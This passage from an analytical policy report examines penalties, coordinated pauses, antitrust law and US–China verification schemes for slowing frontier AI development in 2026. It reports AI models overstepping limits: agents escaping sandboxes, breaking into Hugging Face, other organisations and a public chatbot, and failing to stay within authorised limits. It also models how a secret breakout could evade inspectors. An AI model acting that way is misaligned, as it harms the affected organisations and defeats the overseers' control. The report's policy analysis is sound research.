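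Courts are also slow. California sued four months after the attack, and a trial and appeals could last for years. If a company values each quarter's profit at 90% of the previous quarter's, a penalty three years away counts for only 28% as much as one imposed today. To offset a first-move gain of 44 units, the penalty would then have to be about 156. Interest on the award could make up for the delay if the company expects to still exist when it has to pay. Interest won't deter a company that expects the race to be over by then and to have ended up either dominant or bankrupt. An early injunction is more likely to affect that company's choice.

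### Damages for a near miss

The threat of damages cannot deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would leave no court to award them or nobody alive to claim them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked.

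Suppose a careless testing programme has a 10% chance of causing a survivable accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. To make the developer bear that cost through survivable accidents alone, a court would have to charge it $10 billion for each one, in addition to the actual damage.

The Hugging Face attack is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind, and it shows the practical difficulty. A court would need a figure for the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for actual harm. If the actual harm is $1 million, the extra award would usually have to be less than $10 million. Legislation might allow more, but it would have to survive a constitutional challenge. California's suit avoids the limit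 by seeking civil penalties and an injunction instead of damages, but the $2,500 figure for those penalties is low.

### New rules in Europe and a Californian proposal

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defect causes death, injury or certain damage to property and data. To help victims trace harm to a product, courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its role in the harm, if the claim is plausible and the technology is so complex that proving either would be excessively hard for the victim.

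But the directive would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, not companies. It also covers only products on the market, and the main model in the attack was an unreleased internal OpenAI model. The directive compensates people for damage they have suffered, so a manufacturer owes nothing for a near miss. This gives a developer good reason to test a product before selling it, but little reason to be careful while building the next one, which is when developers race for capability.

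California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have let developers ask a state-approved private body to certify their AI. In return, they would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This protection could be valuable to a company that expects large claims, and it would cost the state little. But certifiers might compete for customers by lowering their standards. A developer with an easily earned certificate would then face smaller damages without being any safer, and its rivals would have a reason to look for an equally lenient certifier.

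## Coordinated slowdown among companies, July to December 2026

A developer that fears lawsuits may test its models more carefully, but it still falls behind any rival that doesn't. It would fall behind much less if all developers slowed down together. Between July and December 2026, the heads of several AI companies said they wanted something like this, and OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own work. But no company is known to have paused because a rival had done so.

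### From the staff letter to Amodei's first essay

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI progress. The letter did not commit any company to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added that he wanted companies to begin designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

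The first steps that slowed a company's own work followed accidents. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Three days after that, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The two pauses came close together, but each company was repairing its own security.

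The talk became more ambitious in September. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's plea for a slowdown on 9 September. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause to be coordinated with rival companies.

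Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. The first step in his plan was embedded evaluators. The second was for frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked capability development, and the third was to extend coordination to other governments, including authoritarian ones. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman matched only the pledge on evaluators. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

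### The autumn pauses and the models that kept coming

In late September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. According to a Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

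These steps delayed other work at OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. But a pause that follows a company's own accident does little to break a cycle of unsafe behaviour. A company whose agents keep escaping has reason to stop even if every rival carries on, so rivals learn little from the pause about whether it would hold back when its systems were working. They also have no particular reason to copy it.

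Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes. Frontier models take months to build, so Google had probably started work on these before OpenAI paused, and may have released them on its original schedule. The releases therefore don't show that Google took advantage of the pause.

The companies calling for a slower pace kept releasing models too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 later that month, according to Mowshowitz. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* (4 November) cites an earlier Washington Post report that made the same observation about both companies. A rival watching only the products would have seen no sign of restraint to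 reciprocate. The releases don't prove that the pauses were fake, though, because a training pause may not affect releases for months.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment first. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following.

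Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. It would use up 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, so the real loss is probably smaller.

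Anthropic's delay was closer to a cooperative move than OpenAI's pauses, because no accident forced it. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He looked to Congress to make other companies comply.

Altman and Brockman replied a few hours later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and society could relax these limits as safety methods improve. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, and OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes their claim that OpenAI had already paused training in September at a "real competitive cost".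 They complained that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. They did not specify in the post who would enforce the limits, and reports of it mention no new delay to match Anthropic's.

A short delay lets a company find out whether rivals will follow without losing much ground. If OpenAI or Google had also delayed, Anthropic could have extended its pause at less risk. If they had used the time to get ahead, Anthropic would have lost weeks but probably not the whole race. This works only if rivals believe the delay is real.

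### Share sales and advantages for incumbents

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. A personal newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, argues that no outsider can check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date, will know when pretraining starts and decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company had listed the delay as a risk to the business in a filing for investors on 26 October. After the listing, Amodei presented it to the public as an example of responsible conduct. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but the newsletter acknowledges that the essay may not have been the cause, since index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close.

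The filing is also the best available evidence that Anthropic did delay something, because a company that misleads investors in such a document risks legal trouble, as the newsletter accepts. METR's staff inside Anthropic could provide better evidence by confirming the planned and actual dates. Those dates matter much more than Anthropic's motive to a rival deciding whether to slow down, because the rival needs to know that Anthropic has really stopped.

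Other critics suspect that established companies want rules that keep out newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the start-up Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could afford to comply, and that Amodei says nothing about who would keep the regulators honest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators.

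The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while the companies are arguing for AI rules in public, before an audience that distrusts them. His reply fits Amodei's essays better than it fits a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which was leaked in October.

The content of Amodei's proposal is a better defence. It would apply only to frontier companies, so small start-ups would escape the burden until they reached the frontier. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also says that states should remain free to set stricter rules and that complying with the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company looking mainly for protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite.

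### What speed limits and shared prizes do to the payoffs

In the 2026 race experiment, almost all of the first-move gain comes from getting half a step ahead and winning the whole prize. A speed limit could prevent this by making Unsafe work no faster than Safe work. Splitting the prize equally, whoever finishes first, would make the lead worthless. The following payoffs are arithmetic on the published game, for a nine-round race against a rival that always plays Safe:

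| The company's choice | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One Unsafe move under the original rules | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| One Unsafe move with a speed limit or an equal split | 59.7 | 56.4 | 54.4 |
| Unsafe in every round with a speed limit or an equal split | 64.4 | 28.6 | 7.2 |

At the 60% and 90% caps, a company no longer gains from Unsafe work. At the 10% cap it still gains a little, because Unsafe work earns more in each round. With a speed limit in place, a charge of 0.8 units per Unsafe move would remove that gain, compared with about 50 units without the limit. A legislature that limited speed could therefore rely on much smaller penalties.

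Both measures also weaken the motive to retaliate. Under the original rules at the 60% cap, a company that stays Safe after a rival's one Unsafe move finishes with 8.6 units, but it gets 56 if it copies the move. With a speed limit or an equal split, it does better to stay Safe, because it gets 58.6 units that way and 56 by copying the move.

Partial measures achieve less. If a limit reduced the Unsafe speed from 1.5 steps to 1.1, one Unsafe move would still put a company a tenth of a step ahead and win it the whole prize. Sharing the prize would remove the advantage of a single Unsafe move only if the loser received at least 47% of it at the 60% cap, or 45% at the 90% cap. A partial limit should be more useful in a real market, where a tiny lead rarely wins everything.

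An equal split has a weakness in this game because losers are exempt from setbacks. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a company could play Unsafe in eight rounds out of nine, finish second and keep half the prize with no risk of a setback. It would earn 66.6 units, compared with 55.4 for staying Safe. Real developers have no such exemption, so they would have less reason to do this.

Amodei wants Congress to set a speed limit in the form of a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's improvement over it. If the new model made research 50% faster, for example, a 14-day wait would set the company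 back by about five days, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 20 to 30 days. The setback grows as AI takes over more of the research, which is when Amodei most wants to slow things down.

He also proposes that regulators block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to limits on compute, but gives no figures for the thresholds.

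Any such limit gives companies a new incentive to break it in secret. In the experiment's terms, a company that broke the 60% cap undetected would regain the full first-move gain of 44 units, so speed limits need the monitoring and penalties described earlier.

### Sharing the gains, with a tax on cooperation

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, combines shared gains with a tax. The proposal builds on Tan's model of a shared catastrophe, in which deployment costs I and the system is safe with probability π. If the follower receives a share S of the prize, a player prefers to lead once the prize exceeds

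I / [(1−2S)π].

Sharing raises this threshold, so it takes a larger prize to make companies rush to deploy. The next table applies Kapelko's formulas to the earlier example, where I is 10, π is 60% and each player loses 200 in a catastrophe. The last column shows the probability that the system is safe above which the suicide region disappears, so that nobody deploys while expecting to lose by it.

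| Follower's share | Prize at which leading becomes better than following | Chance of safety that closes the suicide region |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 100% |
| 10% | 21 | 99.4% |
| 25% | 33 | 97.5% |
| 40% | 83 | 90% |

A small share barely helps, but a 40% share has a large benefit because companies wait longer and safety researchers have less left to achieve.

Kapelko adds a matchmaker, a voluntary regulator that arranges deals in which two developers share computing power, data or research results. A deal makes both companies' projects more valuable, which by itself would bring deployment closer and increase the danger. The matchmaker therefore charges a fee equal to the extra expected harm (a Pigouvian tax). The fees pay for alignment research, which gradually makes deployment safer. A company that tried to avoid the fee by dealing directly with a partner would lose access to future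 deals.

Under Kapelko's assumptions, the fund eventually closes the suicide region, but perhaps not before somebody deploys. When there is little other safety research, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by only about 30%. Some alignment research also makes models more capable. If too much of the money ends up improving capabilities, arranging more deals speeds up the race and cannot make the scheme work.

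Another problem is that the fee rises with the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose two years of safety research have produced a 60% chance of safety, and the prize grows by 50% a year. By Kapelko's formulas, once a catastrophe cost each player about 1.4 times the combined value of both companies' projects, the fee would exceed all the value the deal creates, and companies would refuse to take part. A worldwide disaster could easily cost more than that, so the scheme may fail where it matters most, unless the matchmaker charges less than the formulas require.

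### How much safety a slowdown can buy

Even a slowdown that everyone observes doesn't necessarily make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of danger. A model that is already in use may cause a catastrophe at any time, so this risk grows with every month it is in use. Training a stronger model brings a second risk, which depends on how far capability advances but not on how fast. The monthly hazard is

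λ = [h(F) + k(F)v] e^(−S),

where F is the level of capability and v is the speed at which it rises. The terms h and k measure the danger of using a model and of advancing beyond it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to it halves the hazard. If a company slows down without learning anything about safety, it spends more months exposed to the first risk and doesn't reduce the second.

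Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month. The deadline limits how late each new level of capability may arrive, so that a rival cannot take the lead. The numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published shortly after the staff letter. The group's example assumes that AI, developed at full speed, would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that people lose control. It also assumes that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

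In this scenario the final model would be about 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, and with all of the company's compute in safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so the company could keep both promises only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. By the same arithmetic, the minimum would rise to 72% if the rival needed only six months to catch up. Nobody has measured this productivity, and if it were half what Gan assumes, the company could not keep both promises on any schedule.

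Gan proposes that a company spend a year on safety research alone and then follow its original development path exactly a year late. Because compute quadruples in a year in this scenario, the delayed path takes an eighth of the company's compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The company can keep both promises under this plan if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains.

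Customers would receive nothing for 30 months under this version of the plan, so a company that depends on selling AI is unlikely to adopt it voluntarily. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with 7.5 months of learning would reduce the value customers receive over five years by only about 4%.

The effect of a pause depends heavily on when it starts. In the same scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. A pause that begins after about month 16 increases the danger if the company does only its usual amount of safety research, because the current model is already dangerous and little future risk is left to prevent. Companies that wait for a serious accident before slowing down might therefore wait too long.

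By our rough calculation from the formula, a six-week pause at the start of Gan's scenario would lower the risk from 75% to about 71% with the usual amount of safety research, or to about 66% if all research compute moved to safety. Anthropic's delay lies somewhere between a pause and business as usual, since the company moved staff to safety but continued smaller experiments.

These percentages only illustrate the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for comparable dangers. The early pause looks best partly because Gan's baseline scenario includes the assumption that what researchers learn from today's models will protect against much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge did not carry over and research became three times as productive with stronger models, the best time to pause would move to month nine. Gan leaves out the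 behaviour of rivals and assumes that companies obey the rules, so the model can show what an agreement might achieve but not whether companies would keep it.

### What the law lets competitors agree

American developers could break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing and plain agreements to restrict output. They judge others by their effects on competition, and they might give a safety agreement this more lenient treatment.

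Two precedents are discouraging. In 1969 the American government sued the major carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would have to make a similar argument.

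Without such an agreement, each company may still delay a model on its own, as Anthropic did, and companies may jointly ask Congress for regulation. They can also develop safety standards together if the process is open and the standards do not serve mainly to exclude competitors. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is riskier, because a regulator could treat it as an invitation to collude. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that all developers pause related work whenever one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and names antitrust law as one of the main obstacles.

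Existing antitrust exemptions are a poor fit for a coordinated slowdown. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act shields registered joint research projects from triple damages, so it could help companies that work together on safety. But it doesn't generally cover agreements that restrict what members research outside the project, as a limit on capability research would. The Defense Production Act is a closer fit because it lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could create a similar exemption for agreements to pace AI development, with officials attending the companies' meetings to keep the discussion to safety and away from prices and customers. Kapelko's matchmaker might also need an exemption, because its deals would have close competitors pool computing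 power and data.

A limit set by Congress, as Amodei proposes, would avoid most of the problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. It would also bind American companies that never wanted to slow down, but not their Chinese competitors.

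## Coordinated slowdown between the United States and China

An American law could slow every developer in the United States without slowing any in China. A slowdown in both countries would require an agreement between their governments. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither promised to slow down.

### The September agreement

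President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House then announced a channel for dealing with incidents involving advanced AI, and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides were discussing how to communicate about uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). The White House set no opening date for the channel. It also didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

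China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the channel and the dialogue, but used a different name for the technology. The White House wrote that the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The ministry kept using "artificial intelligence" and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. "Super intelligence" might cover only the most advanced systems, while "artificial intelligence" covers everything already in use, so the two governments may have different incidents in mind.

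Trump ruled out a slowdown the day after the summit, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his estimate that the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and his view that a country in the lead should not open up its technology. Amodei estimated a smaller lead of no more than six to 12 months in most cases.

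Beijing's statements call for safety and cooperation without proposing a slowdown. On 16 November a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. She replied that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups around it (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). She asked all sides to promote both AI's development and its governance.

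### What the November exchange produced

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later.

The clearest result was about military AI. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement restricts how a military uses AI but not how fast anyone develops it. Bessent said it would not affect competition between the two countries, and he argued that America's lead was its best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

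Other accounts were vaguer. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency's summary in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least some minimum limits, but when asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day he said the two countries could build safeguards together, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

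The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the meeting, and the American government had not yet published its own account. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

An incident channel could still prevent a retaliation that neither side wants. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese laboratory's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick, believable warning could correct that mistake before Beijing retaliated. The channel would not stop a rival from racing deliberately.

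### Why governments are harder to bind than companies

No court can reliably fine the United States or China, order either to stop or award its bond to someone else, as a court can with a company. Each government therefore has to enforce an agreement mainly by threatening to race again. Governments can also run secret programmes and punish people who reveal them. Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic because it invited them, but an intelligence agency is much less likely to invite inspectors from a rival power.

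The stakes are also different, because a government may fear that the loser of an AI race will lose the next war. Root (2026) models this fear in a series of games between the two countries in a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium both countries sabotage each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse.

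The result for repeated play differs from that of the simpler games described earlier, where repetition made cooperation easier. In those games, the players began every round on equal terms. If a lead in one round makes a country stronger in the next, repetition also raises the value of getting ahead early.

Root's last model adds risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. These risks could make cooperation against proliferation possible. In Tan's model, by contrast, the prospect of a shared catastrophe deters neither side once each expects the other to deploy. Evidence about the danger may therefore help only if each government also believes that the other will act on it.

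The country that is behind may be more willing to take risks. In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study how much risk states accept when racing to develop dangerous technology. An illustration, which is not theirs, shows when a laggard takes more risk than the leader. Suppose winning is worth 100 and a disaster is worth 0. Cutting safety raises a country's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but adds a 10% chance of disaster.

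| Value of losing safely | Country's chance of winning | Expected value if it stays safe | Expected value if it cuts safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% (leader) | 70 | 67.5 |
| 0 | 30% (laggard) | 30 | 31.5 |
| 50 | 70% (leader) | 85 | 78.8 |
| 50 | 30% (laggard) | 65 | 60.8 |

The laggard cuts safety only when it considers defeat as bad as disaster, because it then has little to lose. It would stay safe if it were so far behind that cutting safety barely improved its chances, or if it could live reasonably well with second place. A leader that wants a cautious rival therefore has a reason to share some benefits, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's refusal to open up American technology.

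### How growing compute weakens an agreement

In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Under the agreement, each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

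Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a pause of this kind could last if either side might cheat. The danger is a breakout, a secret advance that succeeds before the other side can respond. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and improves in two ways, through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. If the follower's own research moved at a constant speed a, it would catch up with a stationary leader in

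ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months,

where G is the initial gap in capability and δ is the share of the remaining gap that learning from the leader closes each month. Gan sets δ at about 10.6%. The follower learns less as it draws closer, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

Compute keeps growing during the pause because the agreement restricts what each country does with its chips but not how many it installs. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A later breakout therefore starts from the same capability but with more chips. After a year of compliance, the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7.

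This shortens the time inspectors have to find a breakout. A ten-month detection target, for example, would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later a cheater would have overtaken the leader by the time inspectors detected the breakout.

### A worked example

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement and 1.0 for an open race. A successful breakout yields 3.2, and waiting while the rival advances yields 0.6. If inspectors find a breakout in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in the open race.

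Let q be the chance of finding a breakout in time. A country does no better by cheating when

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5, that is, q ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

If inspectors find an ongoing breakout at an average rate of m times a month, the probability that they find it within w months is q = 1 − e^(−mw). For q to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. Twelve months into the pause, w is 8.61, so m must be at least 0.0445. Monitoring at that rate reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, or 1.20, from 2.5 to 1.30. Both countries still accept the agreement because 1.30 is more than they would get from the open race.

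| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | What each country has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, the difference between its payoffs from cooperating and racing. This is enough only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up, and its catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. The agreement then stops being worthwhile, even though nobody has cheated and the visible gap has not changed. By month 24 the agreement leaves each country with less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

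### How long a pause could last

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Gan's calculations are for a planned pause of 36 months, and they show how much the result depends on the terms:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| A country needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
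| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

Matching safety research helps because it makes the agreement safer, and so more valuable, for both countries. Agreement is much harder with a follower that has as much compute as the leader, since it could catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement with such a rival could at least begin if the monitoring cost were halved.

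A long lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. If a rival has equal compute and learns nothing from the leader, an agreement at the baseline cost can start only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead. In Gan's model, a lead of the size Trump claims would make a mutual pause safer for the United States, although Trump treats that lead as a reason not to slow down. However, if China expected to lose an open race, it would gain less by cooperating and have more reason to cheat.

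Gan chose the payoffs, and the result is sensitive to them. The published formulas imply that no agreement could start at the baseline cost if a successful breakout were worth more than about 3.9 instead of 3.2. A government that believes whoever wins AI wins everything would probably put the value much higher. In the earlier calculation for the 2026 race, where one unanswered Unsafe move won the whole prize, monitoring that led only to retaliation had to be almost perfect.

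Deterrence can hold even if a breakout would probably succeed. With a 32% chance of timely detection, 68% of attempts would succeed. Even if both countries put everything they gained from cooperating into monitoring, the chance of catching a breakout that began on the first day would be only about 49%.

The threat to resume development must also be credible. It is credible in the example, because racing has a higher payoff than waiting. But Gan also tests the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather fall behind than join such a race, so its threat is not credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then last until month 10.4. A greater fear of catastrophe can therefore make a pause harder to enforce.

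### What inspectors could check

Chips are probably the easiest thing to verify because they are physical objects, few companies make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre uses too much electricity to be easy to hide. Inspectors could compare a country's declared chips with production records and visit the declared sites. If both countries allowed large training runs only at those sites, inspectors could also check the records of each run against the computing power it should have used.

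Counting chips would not show who was using them. A Chinese company can rent computing power in another country, which is why Washington restricted remote access in November. American sales records also cover a smaller share of China's chips as it builds more of its own. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it could buy with a licence.

Some activities would be much harder to verify. Inspectors would have to see inside a data centre to know whether its chips were training a model. Researchers can develop a better training method with few chips, and a spy can carry a model's weights out of the building. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is only as productive as research using 1.7% of the leader's compute, because most of the follower's early progress comes from learning what the leader knows. If two countries had similar stocks of chips, inspectors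 who accounted for 98% of them could still miss a programme of that size.

Better protection of research and model weights could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time. But inspections could shorten that time if inspectors learned how the leader trained its models. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so this security risk would be an additional drawback.

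### The lesson of START and its limits

The United States and the Soviet Union developed verification alongside the limits in START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. An American government paper of May 1989 distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation would matter, and having countermeasures ready in time. That September, the two governments agreed to try out some verification measures before finishing the treaty. START then combined limits on missiles, bombers and warheads with data exchanges and on-site inspections.

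The United States and China could likewise count chips and inspect a few data centres before agreeing to any pause. This would reveal problems while mistakes would still do little harm. It would also save time later. If inspectors needed the first six months of a pause to set up, they would use almost a third of the 18.9 months in Gan's example.

The comparison fails in several ways. A long-range missile has one main purpose, while the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. When each side had thousands of warheads, a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance much, but one hidden AI programme might. An AI programme's capabilities can also double in six months, while a missile's power stays the same after it is built.

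Nuclear arms control was not easy either. After his visit to China, Trump said it was very hard for a leader with 4,000 nuclear weapons to agree to give up half, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. A country that believes it is winning an AI race would face a similar difficulty.

### Whether a pause makes its last stretch more dangerous

A long pause could end in a faster and less stable race than the one it interrupted. If compute doubled every six months, each country would have 64 times as much after three years. In Gan's scenario, the final stretch before AI outperforms top human experts takes 18 months at full speed. With the extra compute, it would take the leader only 3.6 months. Governments would have far less time to notice a problem or respond to each other.

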